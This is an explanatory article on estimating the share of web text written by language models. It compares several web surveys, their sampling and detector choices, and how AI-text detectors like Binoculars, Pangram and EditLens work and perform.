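# Measuring How Much of the Web's Text Is Machine Generated, and Why It Matters for AI Alignment

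## What machine-generated web text is and where alignment depends on human text

Machine-generated web text, also called AI-generated text, is text on public web pages that a language model produced in whole or in substantial part. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment in a passage. By repeatedly adding its prediction to the passage and predicting again, it can write an email, an essay or a product page. The public took up these programs after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and their output has been spreading over the web since, often without a label. Researchers disagree about the amount. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts it at a tenth of English-language pages, while *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan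 and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about a quarter of pages in all languages.

The share of web text that is machine generated matters for AI alignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and notes that these humans may be the developers, the users or society as a whole. Whichever group is meant, a developer needs evidence of what its members intend, and much of that evidence is text they wrote or judgments they gave.

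### Generated, edited and translated text

Fully generated text is the clearest case. For example, someone asks a chatbot for 800 words on cleaning a cast-iron pan and posts the answer unchanged on a cooking site.

AI-edited text is written by a person and then revised by a model, as when a customer writes a restaurant review, asks a chatbot to make it more descriptive, and posts the new version. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the extent of the revision varies widely. A model told to "Fix any mistakes" corrected only spelling and grammar, but when told to "Make it more descriptive", it kept the writer's ideas and rewrote much of the wording. Such requests are common. The paper cites an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the messages about writing asked the chatbot to work on the user's own text.

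Editing makes authorship hard to divide. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, each word has one author, but if a model paraphrases the person's paragraph, both have contributed to every sentence. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, therefore ask separately who had a text's ideas and who wrote its prose, which gives four combinations. The distinction affects what a text is good evidence of. When a model edits a customer's restaurant review, the result still records what the customer thought of the soup, but it is poor evidence of how customers write. When a person retells a model's plot in their own words, the ideas are the model's and the prose is the person's, so a check based only on wording will classify the text as human.

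There is no agreed standard for how much AI editing makes a human text count as machine-generated. One of the test sets that Desai and colleagues used includes a level of editing that changes a median of 2% of the words, and they label the edited texts as AI prose. The commercial detector Pangram applies a threshold and classifies very lightly edited text as human. Because these definitions differ so much, Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on edited text. Surveys of the web can also define machine-generated text differently without either definition being wrong.

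Machine-translated text is the oldest kind of machine-generated text on the web. A site owner might run an English article of tips for new boat owners through translation software and publish it in a dozen languages. Free translation has been online since 1997, and Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, found evidence of its use in web crawls from December 2017 to February 2020, well before chatbots. They matched up 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. About 57% of those sentences had counterparts in at least two other languages, and the more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations scored on an automatic measure of quality. Human translators would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so Thompson and colleagues concluded that machines had done most of the translating. In a sample of the most widely translated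 English sentences, the majority came from low-quality articles, probably written to earn advertising money.

This history complicates most measurements, because they use the years before capable language models were in wide use as a control period and assume that pages from those years are human written. Visokay and colleagues, for instance, use crawls from 2019 to 2021, and accept that earlier models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 had put a little text online by then. The assumption looks safe enough for English, but a page in another language may be a machine translation of something a person wrote. Desai and colleagues suspected this of non-English documents, so they left them all out of the set they trusted to be human.

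### Three places where human text serves as evidence

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text over weeks or months, and by learning to predict them it picks up grammar, facts and manners of speaking. Much of this text comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has repeatedly copied public pages since 2008. Visokay and colleagues count about 2.7 billion captured pages in an average crawl. Developers filter the archive before training on it, so a survey of Common Crawl describes the text before filtering, not the final training data.

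A freshly pretrained model continues text and has no particular tendency to help anyone. To change that, developers collect preference data, which show which of two or more answers people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, explains that developers use this indirect method because nobody can write down what people want as a formula, but people can tell a better answer from a worse one and find that far easier than writing a good answer themselves. A rater reads two answers to the same question and marks a preference, perhaps on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The mark is relative, so if both answers are wrong, the rater picks the one that is less wrong.

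Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, on these choices. It assigns each answer a score, and training adjusts it until the answers people preferred score higher. The reward model can score far more answers than human raters could, and developers tune the language model to produce answers that it scores highly. Because people contribute the choices and a language model usually writes the answers, finding machine text in a preference dataset does not show that the human contribution has been replaced.

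Ground truth is the set of answers, labels or reference texts against which an evaluation scores a model. To grade a translation system, for example, a tester may compare its output with a human translator's version of the same passage. If a translation program produced the supposedly human version, the system scores higher when its output resembles that program's. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, warn that people who build datasets from the web often mistake machine translation for human translation. They add that when a translator corrects a machine's draft, the result can resemble machine output more than a translation written without one does.

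All three uses assume that the data comes from people. Developers treat a pretraining corpus as evidence of what people know and how they talk, preference data as evidence of what they want, and ground truth as evidence of what a competent person would accept as right. When a language model has written the text or made the judgment, and nothing marks it, developers mistake a fact about the model for one about people. They may then train the next model towards the habits of the last one, or score it well for sharing them, which is why it matters to measure how much text is machine generated.

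If one model wrote most of 10,000 pages recommending the same houseplant, the pages are closer to one recommendation copied many times than to evidence that the plant is popular. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found signs of this repetition in pages from 2022 to 2025. Pages that their detector marked as AI-generated or AI-assisted were on average 33% more alike in meaning than the others, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. Subject matter may explain some of the gap, since site owners probably don't choose at random which pages to write with a chatbot. The study also found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of factual errors, so the case for concern does not depend on machine text being false.

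Machine-generated text becomes a problem when there is no record of its origin, whether or not it is bad for training. Developers use synthetic data, meaning text that they generate on purpose, and many replace some human raters with AI ones. In those cases, they know what they have and can allow for it.

Dolezal and colleagues think the damage will probably be limited to pretraining, because the later, alignment-related stages mostly use newly generated data or data from simulated environments. This seems right about web pages, since developers do not scrape preferences from a crawl. But new data can also contain machine output in place of human judgment. A paid rater can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict, and Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown. The share of web text that is machine generated therefore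 cannot be used to estimate how much of raters' work is, which has to be measured separately.

### How visible the substitution is

Most readers cannot tell machine-generated text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated? (2026)* reviews earlier experiments, including six in which 4,600 participants judged whether a person or a model had written short self-descriptions. They were right 50 to 52% of the time, which is about chance. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. *Can Humans Tell? (2026)* reports 2,318 judgments on news text from six families of models, and people could not tell the difference there either. People who use language models for their own writing every day are an exception. They identify machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy and can point to the phrases that gave it away.

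Software now does much better than the ordinary reader, at least on text that a model wrote from start to finish. Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of such texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English documents written by people, and Pangram flagged none. The leading commercial models did worse on human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, recognising the machine's prose 77 to 81% of the time. Machine translation is even harder to detect. Yemanberhan and colleagues tested three strong models from 2025 on single English sentences, and none caught more than 30% of the machine translations when given no examples.

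Checking web pages for these signs costs money. Desai and colleagues report that the cheaper commercial option, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, costs $27 per 1,000 documents. At that rate, checking the roughly 1.6 billion pages with usable text in an average crawl would cost about $43 million. Small open detectors cost far less to run but make more errors. Researchers therefore run an affordable detector on samples and then have to work out what its flags mean.

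### Reading a detector's flags on 1,000 pages

A detector is a program that scores a text for how likely it is to be machine generated. The researcher picks a cutoff, and the detector flags every text that scores above it. Suppose a language model wrote 50 of 1,000 pages and people wrote the other 950, and the detector catches every machine-generated page but wrongly flags 1% of the human ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
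|---|---|---|---|
| Machine generated | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Human written | 9.5 | 940.5 | 950 |
| All pages | 59.5 | 940.5 | 1,000 |

(The half pages are averages over many such samples.) Four terms describe the table:

- **Prevalence** is the true share of machine-generated pages, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%.
- **Flagged share** is the share of all pages that the detector marks, here about 60 in 1,000, or 6%.
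- **False positive rate** is the share of human-written pages that the detector wrongly flags, here 1%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of machine-generated pages that it flags, here 100%.

About 9.5 of the 59.5 flags fall on human pages, so roughly one flag in six is wrong. This share is much higher than the 1% false positive rate because that rate applies only to human pages, which outnumber machine-generated ones nineteen to one. If 250 of the 1,000 pages were machine generated, about 7.5 of the detector's 257.5 flags would be wrong, or 3%. If none were, the detector would still flag ten human pages, and all of its flags would be wrong.

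Something close to that last case appears in real data. In samples from the first half of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the detector that Bestvater and colleagues used flagged 1.09% of .com pages, or roughly 320 of 29,366. Pew Research Center, which published the survey, attributes such early flags to the detector misclassifying human writing.

Real detectors also miss some machine-generated pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the same open detector, at the cutoff they chose, catches about 72.5% of fully generated English text from sources outside its training data. In the table, it would correctly flag 36 of the 50 machine-generated pages and add 9.5 false flags, for a flagged share of 4.6%. This is closer to the true 5% than the perfectly sensitive detector's 6%, even though one flag in five is now wrong and the detector misses 14 machine-generated pages. The flagged share can therefore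 be close to the true prevalence because two errors happen to cancel, and readers can't tell from the share alone whether this has happened.

The false positive rate can also change between the laboratory and the web. Visokay and colleagues set their cutoff to give a rate of 1% on a standard collection of human English texts, but on English-only pages from the control period the rate was 4.5%. At that rate, and with perfect sensitivity, the detector in the table would make about 43 false flags and 50 correct ones, so nearly half of what it flagged would be human writing. The false flags on the control pages clustered by website, which suggests that the detector was reacting more to page templates than to the prose.

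## Deciding what to count and where to sample it

Even with a perfect detector, researchers measuring how much of the web is machine generated would have to choose which texts to test and how much AI writing makes a text count. Four surveys of English pages differed in these choices, and their headline figures range from 10% to 74%.

In the Pew survey, Bestvater and colleagues flagged 10% of the pages in a July 2026 crawl. Dolezal and colleagues used the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages, and flagged about 35% of new pages by mid-2025. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026), the marketing agency Graphite put the share at about half of new articles. In *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, Law (2025) used data from Ahrefs, a search-marketing software company, and found some AI content on 74% of new pages.

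| Survey | Sample | Filters | Detector and cutoff | Share counted as AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 pages from each of 49 Common Crawl crawls, January 2021 to July 2026 | English | Open Pangram, score of at least 0.2 out of 1 | 10% of the July 2026 crawl; 35% of its pages dated after ChatGPT's release |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Internet Archive, target of 10,000 new pages a month, August 2022 to May 2025, one per host | English; longest paragraph at least 100 words | Pangram v3, AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% by mid-2025 |
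| Graphite | 55,400 Common Crawl articles dated January 2020 to March 2026 | English; article markup; at least 100 words | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero, mostly AI | 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026 |
| Law | 900,000 pages that Ahrefs's crawler first found in April 2025, one per domain | English | Ahrefs's own detector, any AI content | 74.2% |

(A host is the part of a web address that names the site, such as blog.example.com. Article markup is a label in a page's code that tells search engines the page is an article.)

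### Pages, articles, sites or words

In a hypothetical web of 100 sites, one is a content farm with 10,000 pages, all written by a model, and the other 99 have 100 pages each, all written by people. About half of the pages are machine generated, but only 1% of the sites are. If the farm's pages average 500 words and the human-written pages average 1,000, the model wrote about a third of the words.

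Bestvater and colleagues count pages, so a site with a million pages in the crawl has a million chances of entering the sample. Dolezal and colleagues and Law take one page per host or domain, which gives a small business the same weight as a national newspaper. This probably raises their figures, because Visokay and colleagues find AI text most often on the least-linked sites, which make up 90% of domains but hold only about two-fifths of the pages with usable text. Dolezal and colleagues describe their result as a share of "newly published websites", but they sampled new pages, some of which may belong to sites that are decades old.

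Graphite required article markup and also used its own classifier to keep only articles and listicles, which excluded home pages, product pages and forum threads. Site owners add article markup largely for search engines, so the sample may lean towards sites that publish to win search traffic. Cheap machine-written articles would appeal most to those sites. Graphite's estimate that half of new articles are machine-written is believable, but it can't be applied to new pages in general.

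None of the four surveys counts words. Words are the natural unit for pretraining because a long page contributes more training text than a short one. Converting a share of pages into a share of words requires the average lengths of machine-generated and human-written pages, as in the content-farm example, and the headline figures don't include those lengths.

### How much AI makes a page count

The detector that Bestvater and colleagues used scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and they counted a page as AI if it scored 0.2 or higher. They chose that cutoff because it brought the results of this free detector close to those of Pangram 3.3, the same company's commercial product, so their 10% figure depends on the company's idea of what an AI-written page is. The two detectors agreed on 96% of the 62,370 pages that the researchers put through both. Because most pages are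 human, their reported Cohen's kappa of 0.61 implies that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement, so the 96% is weaker evidence than it sounds. The two detectors' overall percentages were reasonably close, which matters more for a survey than agreement on any one page.

Pangram v3, which Dolezal and colleagues used, splits a text into AI-generated, AI-assisted and human portions. They counted a page if it fell into either AI class but do not give the numerical cutoffs, so their threshold can't be compared exactly with 0.2.

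Graphite aimed to count only articles that are primarily AI, using a separate rule for each detector. With Copyleaks, an article counts if the detector finds more AI text than human text. With Pangram, an article counts if the AI and AI-assisted portions together outweigh the human portion, so one that a person wrote and a model polished throughout can qualify. GPTZero labels each article as a whole, and Graphite counts both "AI" and "Mixed". These rules are looser than "primarily" suggests, but this makes little difference here because the detectors found few articles in the middle. Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9% of articles, and GPTZero labelled 6.4% as mixed.

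Law reports that the Ahrefs detector classed 71.7% of pages as a mix of AI and human text, only 2.5% as pure AI and 25.8% as pure human. The two samples differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap between the two detectors' results. More likely, the detectors define a mixed page differently.

A threshold of "any AI content" is also very sensitive to small errors. Suppose a detector scores a page in 20 separate passages and wrongly flags 2% of human passages. If the errors are independent, a wholly human page has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of receiving no flags, so about a third of such pages would count as containing AI. Law does not explain how the Ahrefs detector divides up a page or give its false positive rate, so we can't tell how much of the 74% came from such errors.

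Graphite's detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of 15,700 articles dated before ChatGPT, and on average missed less than 2% of 6,000 articles that Graphite had three recent models write. Errors that small could not produce a figure of 50%. But Graphite acknowledges that it did not test articles that a model drafted and a person then reworked.

### Snapshot share and new-page share

Two headlines published within four days of each other reported different measures from the same Pew survey. *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (Constantin, 2026) gave the snapshot share, which is the prevalence among all pages online at one date. Slashdot's *One-Third of Web Pages are Now Written With AI, Says Pew Research* (2026) gave the new-page share, which is the prevalence among pages first published in a given period. Slashdot's headline left out the period, so it described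 the whole web when the figure covered only pages published since ChatGPT.

The two numbers fit together if most of the web is old. Let *x* be the proportion of the crawl published after ChatGPT's release. Suppose the detector flags 35% of those pages and 1% of the older ones, which is roughly what it flagged before ChatGPT existed. The overall flagged share is then

0.35*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*) = 0.10

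which gives *x* = 0.09 / 0.34, or about 26%. In a crawl of 1,000 pages, about 265 would be newer, with 93 flags among them, and 735 would be older, with 7.

This calculation is only an illustration, because most pages carry no date. Bestvater and colleagues found a publication date in the code of 10 to 15% of pages, and they warn that these are not a random subset. Blogs and news sites typically date their pages, and their owners may use chatbots more than owners of other sites do. If the detector flagged only 20% of all newer pages, dated or not, the same equation would give a figure of 47% for newer pages' share of the crawl.

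The undated pages also matter for the headline figure of 35%, which leaves them out. Even if every dated page were newer than ChatGPT, 35% of them would make up at most 5% of the crawl, so about half of the flagged pages, or more, have no date.

Bestvater and colleagues point out that their 35% is similar to Dolezal and colleagues' figure. The match is partly luck, because the two figures cover different periods. The Pew figure covers everything in the crawl dated from December 2022 to July 2026, while Dolezal and colleagues' figure describes pages that the Internet Archive first saved around mid-2025. An average over three and a half years in which AI writing was spreading should be lower than the share at the end of the period.

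The surveys also date pages differently. Dolezal's team date each page by the Internet Archive's first saved copy, but a page may have been online for years before the Archive found it. Counting old human-written pages as new would lower the estimated share of machine-generated text. The team also analyse only that first copy, so they miss pages that owners later rewrote with a chatbot. Law describes the Ahrefs pages as "newly created" in one sentence and newly detected by the crawler in another, but a crawler can detect a page long after it was created.

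The machine-generated share of new pages can stop rising while the share in a snapshot of the web keeps going up. Graphite found that primarily AI-generated articles reached 36% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's launch, 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025, and 49.9% a year later. Graphite guesses that publishers lost interest once they saw such articles do badly in search results. Over roughly the same time, the share of .com pages flagged as machine generated in Bestvater and colleagues' samples rose from 5.5% in the first half of 2025 to 9.4% in the first half of 2026.

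Both can be true, as in a hypothetical web of 1,000 pages, 100 of them machine generated. Each year 200 pages disappear at random and 200 new ones arrive, half of them machine generated. There are 180 machine-generated pages after one year, 244 after two, and about 295 after three. The number of machine-generated pages keeps rising towards 500 even though their share of new pages stays at 50%.

A developer about to train on a crawl needs the snapshot share of that crawl. The new-page share is a better guide to how people write for the web now and to what later crawls will contain.

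### English and everything else

All four surveys cover only English, which is less restrictive than it might seem but still matters. Visokay and colleagues found that, of the pages with usable text in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl, about 36% are only in English, 37% have no English, and 25% mix English with another language. The crawl records no language for the rest. A survey of "English pages" could therefore cover about a third of the web or three-fifths of it, depending on whether it includes the mixed pages.

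Restricting the sample to English probably makes the web look more machine written than it is. After correcting for detector errors, Visokay's team estimated that 33% of English-only pages and 17% of pages with no English were machine written. They are less sure of the second number because detectors are weaker outside English. Machine translation also complicates the count, since researchers surveying Estonian pages, for example, have to decide whether to include a translated page when a person wrote the original.

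### What the archives miss

Common Crawl and the Internet Archive are the usual sources because they are large, public and go back to before ChatGPT. Neither is a list of everything online. Common Crawl contains only pages that its crawler can reach, and Visokay and colleagues list what this leaves out:

- pages behind a login
- text inside apps
- sites that block crawlers, including many of the large social platforms, even where the posts themselves are public

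Bestvater and colleagues add that paywalled sites are probably underrepresented.

These gaps could bias the estimate in either direction. Newspapers with paywalls mostly pay people to write, so leaving them out should raise the estimated share of machine-written text. Leaving out social platforms could raise or lower it, depending on how many of their posts come from bots. Nobody can use a survey of Common Crawl to estimate the share of AI text on Facebook or in a private chat group.

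The Internet Archive has problems too, because its capacity to save pages has grown over the years and popular domains are overrepresented in it. Dolezal and colleagues dealt with this by sampling month by month and taking one page per host. They also dropped any address with more than three parts after the site's name. That rule removes product pages such as example.com/shop/shoes/trail/red, but also blog posts filed by date, such as example.com/2025/03/14/my-garden. Many blogs file their posts that way, so the rule may exclude much personal writing.

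The mix of sites within a source also matters. In the samples that Bestvater and colleagues took in the first half of 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages, and around 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The last figure is only slightly above the rate for those sites before ChatGPT existed, so much of it may be error. A sample with a larger share of .com pages will show more AI text, even if the rate for each kind of site stays the same.

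### Text extraction and length filters

A web page mixes writing with menus, adverts and cookie notices, so software has to extract the writing before a detector can score it. Visokay and colleagues use Trafilatura, a program that tries to keep only the main text. They then drop every page with fewer than 500 characters left, or about 80 English words, because detectors are unreliable on very short passages. Only 58% of the pages in the archive pass. Their estimate that about 24% of pages contain AI text applies only to those pages. If none of the dropped pages contained any AI text, the share of all captured pages would be about 14%.

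A minimum length also excludes whole kinds of writing, such as single posts, comments and short reviews. A long comment thread can meet the minimum, but the detector scores it as one document even though fifty people may have written it.

Dolezal and colleagues classify each page by its longest paragraph and drop the page if that paragraph has fewer than 100 words. A recipe whose longest paragraph is a machine-written introduction therefore counts as AI even if the cook wrote all the instructions. The survey also leaves out pages made up of many short paragraphs.

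What a survey counts and where it samples may explain more of the disagreement between surveys than the choice of detector does. Bestvater and colleagues and Visokay's team used the same open Pangram model on Common Crawl pages captured a month apart. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 10% of English pages, while Visokay's team estimated that 33% of English-only pages were machine generated. Correcting for detector errors accounts for only part of the gap. Visokay's team measured a sensitivity of 72.5% and a false positive rate of 4.5% on English text. At those rates, the detector would still flag about 27% of pages if the true share were 33%.

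The rest has to come from the cutoff, the choice of pages and the handling of the text. Bestvater's team used Common Crawl's ready-made text files, which leave out code and images but keep menus and footers, and they don't mention a minimum length in their methodology. If 42% of their pages were too short for the other survey, and the detector flagged none of those, dropping them would raise the team's figure from 10% to about 17%. Menus and footers around a machine-written article might also lower its score. On pages from before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 1% in one survey and 4.5% in the other, so the second set-up flags pages more readily, regardless of who wrote them. Neither team reports how much each difference contributes. The gap between 10% and 33% is mostly a difference in method, since the web did not change that much in a month.

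### Three misquoted figures

In a machine-translation study, Thompson and colleagues collected only sentences that already had a translation somewhere online, and found that 57% of them appeared in three or more languages. This figure is often misquoted as the share of the web that is AI generated, but the study's crawls predate chatbots, and most sentences in them were left out of the collection. Only 9.4% of the English sentences and 17.5% of the French sentences in the crawls had a translation at all. Some of the 57% must also be originals rather than translations.

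Thompson's team draw an alarming conclusion about less widely used languages, arguing that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all the text online in them.

Law reported that 74% of new pages contain some AI text. Ahrefs classed only 2.5% of pages as pure AI, so it would be badly wrong to say that 74% of new pages are AI generated. The share that was mostly AI lies in between. Law gives 20.5% for pages that were 41 to 70% AI and 15.5% for pages that were 71 to 99% AI, and introduces these as shares of the mixed pages, though the numbers would also make sense as shares of all pages. Between 14% and 28% of all pages were more than half AI on the first reading, and between 18% and 39% on the second.

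The forecast that 90% of online content will be AI generated by 2026 is usually attributed to Europol, the EU's police agency, but Europol made no estimate of its own. *Facing reality?*, its 2022 report on deepfakes, attributes the forecast to unnamed experts in a single sentence, with a footnote to *Deepfakes*, a 2020 book by the writer Nina Schick. The next sentence defines synthetic media as media generated or manipulated using AI, which would include a retouched photograph or a cloned voice as well as text. CIMPLE Explorer, a database of fact-checks, lists a May 2024 verdict of "not verifiable" on the claim from the Norwegian fact-checkers Faktisk.no.

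The 90% prediction can't be tested properly, even now that 2026 is nearly over, because nobody specified what the 90% was a share of. If it meant the text of web pages, it was far too high. The figure has also kept changing. In a September post, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) gave it as 92% and found it reassuring that AI-generated information had reached only about 52% of the internet. UTS credits the 52% to Graphite, whose surveys cover only new English articles.

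## Classifying each text with a detector

Every survey in the previous section uses a detector to decide which pages count as machine generated. Detectors work in one of two ways. Zero-shot detectors measure how predictable a text is to an existing language model, and need no examples of machine writing. Trained classifiers learn the difference from large collections of labelled human and machine texts. Both methods can be applied to any text, unlike watermarking, which requires the developer to build a watermark into the model's output.

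### Scoring how predictable a text is

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the token that actually follows had a probability of 1/2, its "surprise" is −log(1/2), or 0.69. If it had a probability of 1/100, the surprise is 4.6. The average surprise over a whole text is its log-perplexity:

log PPL = −(1/*L*) Σᵢ log *Q*(*x*ᵢ)

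Here *L* is the number of tokens, and *Q*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that model *Q* gave to the token at position *i*, given the tokens before it.

Language models mostly pick likely tokens, so their text tends to have a lower log-perplexity than human writing. A simple detector could flag any text below a cutoff, but a text's subject also affects its log-perplexity. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The request makes both words likely to appear in the answer, but a detector has only the answer, where they are an extremely unlikely pair. The answer's log-perplexity was therefore well above the average for both human and machine text.

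Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second, closely related model, *P*. At each position it works out how surprised *Q* would be on average if *P* had chosen the next token. This average is the log of the cross-perplexity:

log X-PPL = −(1/*L*) Σᵢ Σ_w *P*ᵢ(*w*) log *Q*ᵢ(*w*)

The inner sum runs over every token *w* in the vocabulary. The Binoculars score is the ratio of the two quantities:

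*B* = log PPL / log X-PPL

The denominator measures how surprising a machine's choices would be in the same context, so a low ratio means the text's words were no more surprising than a machine's. In the standard version, *Q* and *P* are two small open models, Falcon-7B-Instruct and Falcon-7B. Human text scores about 1 on average, and Binoculars flags anything below roughly 0.9. The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20 and a score of 0.73, which implies a denominator of about 3.0. Its score was low because the wording was ordinary for such an odd subject.

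In the 2024 tests, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%, without training on ChatGPT's output. Hans and colleagues suspect that it works on unfamiliar models because most models have similar designs and are trained on similar Common Crawl data. If so, it should work less well as new models become less like Falcon.

Binoculars also flags text that its models have memorised. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the 11 famous texts tested fell on the machine side of the cutoff. This is a practical problem for web surveys, which will include plenty of scripture, law and song lyrics.

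### Learning from labelled examples

Most of the surveys use detectors from Pangram, a company that trains a classifier for the task. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the company built an early version. Pangram started with about 28 million human documents dated 2021 or earlier and had language models write counterparts with closely matching content. For example, it would pair a human review of a kettle with a machine-written one. Without this matching, the classifier might learn to label kettle reviews as human-written and encyclopedia articles as machine-written.

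In most such pairs, the two texts are easy to tell apart, so adding more pairs eventually improves the classifier very little. Emi and Spero therefore ran the partly trained classifier over the rest of the human documents, collected those it wrongly flagged as machine generated, had models write counterparts to them, and trained the classifier again on this harder set. This technique, called hard negative mining, lowers the false positive rate for the kinds of writing in the collection.

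It may do less for other kinds. When Emi and Spero kept all email out of the training data, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails made public after the collapse of the energy company Enron. After they trained it on most of those emails, it made no errors on 1,000 they had held back. A classifier can therefore do better on a benchmark than on the web because the benchmark resembles its training data.

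### Scoring the amount of AI editing

A classifier that labels text only as human or machine handles edited text badly. Thai and colleagues built EditLens to estimate how much a model has changed a text. They had three commercial models revise human texts, using instructions from a set of 303, and compared each revision with its original. Their main measure converts both versions into lists of numbers that represent meaning and calculates the distance between them. Untouched human text scores 0 and fully generated text scores 1. EditLens learns to predict this score from the revised text alone, because a detector rarely has access to the original.

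Three people who read a lot of AI text judged which of two revisions contained more AI editing, and their choices agreed moderately well with the measure (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). EditLens also seems to respond specifically to AI editing, not to all revision. One round of AI editing raised the scores of human texts by 0.38 on average but barely changed the scores of machine-generated texts. When human experts edited machine-generated texts, the scores fell by 0.33 on average.

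In a test that sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, EditLens classified 90% correctly, compared with 75% for GPTZero, a rival commercial detector. The test texts came from the same process as EditLens's training texts, which probably helped it. Three of the four people who developed EditLens work at Pangram. On texts from a model it was not trained on, EditLens's F1 score, which reflects both missed texts and false flags, fell from 0.90 to 0.85.

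Pangram based version 3.0 of its commercial detector on this research. To illustrate the scores, the company asked ChatGPT to revise a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro in several ways. The version cleaned up for a literary journal scored 0.52 ("lightly edited"), and the version with more vibrant language scored 0.79 ("moderately edited"). A rewrite in Ishiguro's style scored 0.89 ("fully AI"), even though a person had supplied the argument. A survey that counts only fully AI pages can therefore include pages whose ideas came from a person.

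A single score also doesn't show how the editing is spread out. *MixDetect* (2026) defines the amount of editing as its scope multiplied by its intensity. A page on which a model completely rewrites a quarter of the text therefore gets the same score as a page it edits throughout at a quarter of that intensity. MixDetect estimates the editing word by word, and its totals correlate closely with those of EditLens (0.91 and 0.94).

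Detectors flag more human writing when the definition of AI text is looser. Pangram ran version 3.0 of its detector on peer reviews submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. It labelled about one in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited, one in 5,000 as moderately AI-edited, one in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited, and none as fully AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports the same pattern in college application essays from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero rarely called those essays "AI", but their false positive rates were higher when "mixed" verdicts also counted. For GPTZero, including mixed and low-confidence verdicts raised the rate about tenfold. Surveys that count AI-assisted pages, as Dolezal and colleagues did, therefore need a false positive rate for that broader category.

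Detectors trained only on fully generated text may also miss AI-edited text, because the two differ from human writing in different ways. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) measured 14 features of style, including vocabulary variety and how evenly a text uses its words. Generated text scored higher than human text on both. AI editing increased variety only slightly and made word use less even, so edited text does not simply look like a weaker version of generated text.

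### Error rates on benchmarks

Early benchmarks are now of little use for evaluating the best detectors. RAID, a large benchmark that was once a hard test, takes its human texts from research abstracts, Wikipedia, Reddit and news published before 2022. The detector Binoculars misses 20% of RAID's machine texts at a false positive rate of 5%, and 27% at a rate of 1%. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 of RAID's human texts and on 200 new texts from GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and neither detector made an error. But 200 texts are too few to show that errors are very rare, since a detector with a true error rate of 1.5% would still classify all 200 correctly about one time in 20.

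Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran a larger test. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés, and had four models each write a counterpart to every passage. At a cutoff of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3 to 2.7% of the machine ones, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% and missed 0.3 to 2.9%. A third commercial detector, Originality.ai, flagged only 0.1% but missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. An open detector trained on GPT-2's output flagged 95% of the human passages.

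Jabarian and Imas report even lower error rates when each genre has its own cutoff, but they chose those cutoffs using the same passages they then tested them on. Pangram's best cutoff was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A web survey can't set cutoffs this way, because nobody has labelled the pages by genre or knows which ones people wrote. Novel excerpts also made up half the human passages, and they are longer and cleaner than most web pages.

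In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested what happens when a model imitates a particular writer. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in the same style. Each model then wrote a second piece on the same topic from a short, plain request.

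| Detector | Human passages flagged (of 495) | Plain AI passages missed (of 297) | Imitations missed (of 297) | Scientific imitations missed (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 | 25 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 | 32 | 24 |
| Originality.ai | 19 | 1 | 53 | 29 |

Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses. If they count as detections, Pangram's miss rate on imitations falls from 10% to 6%.

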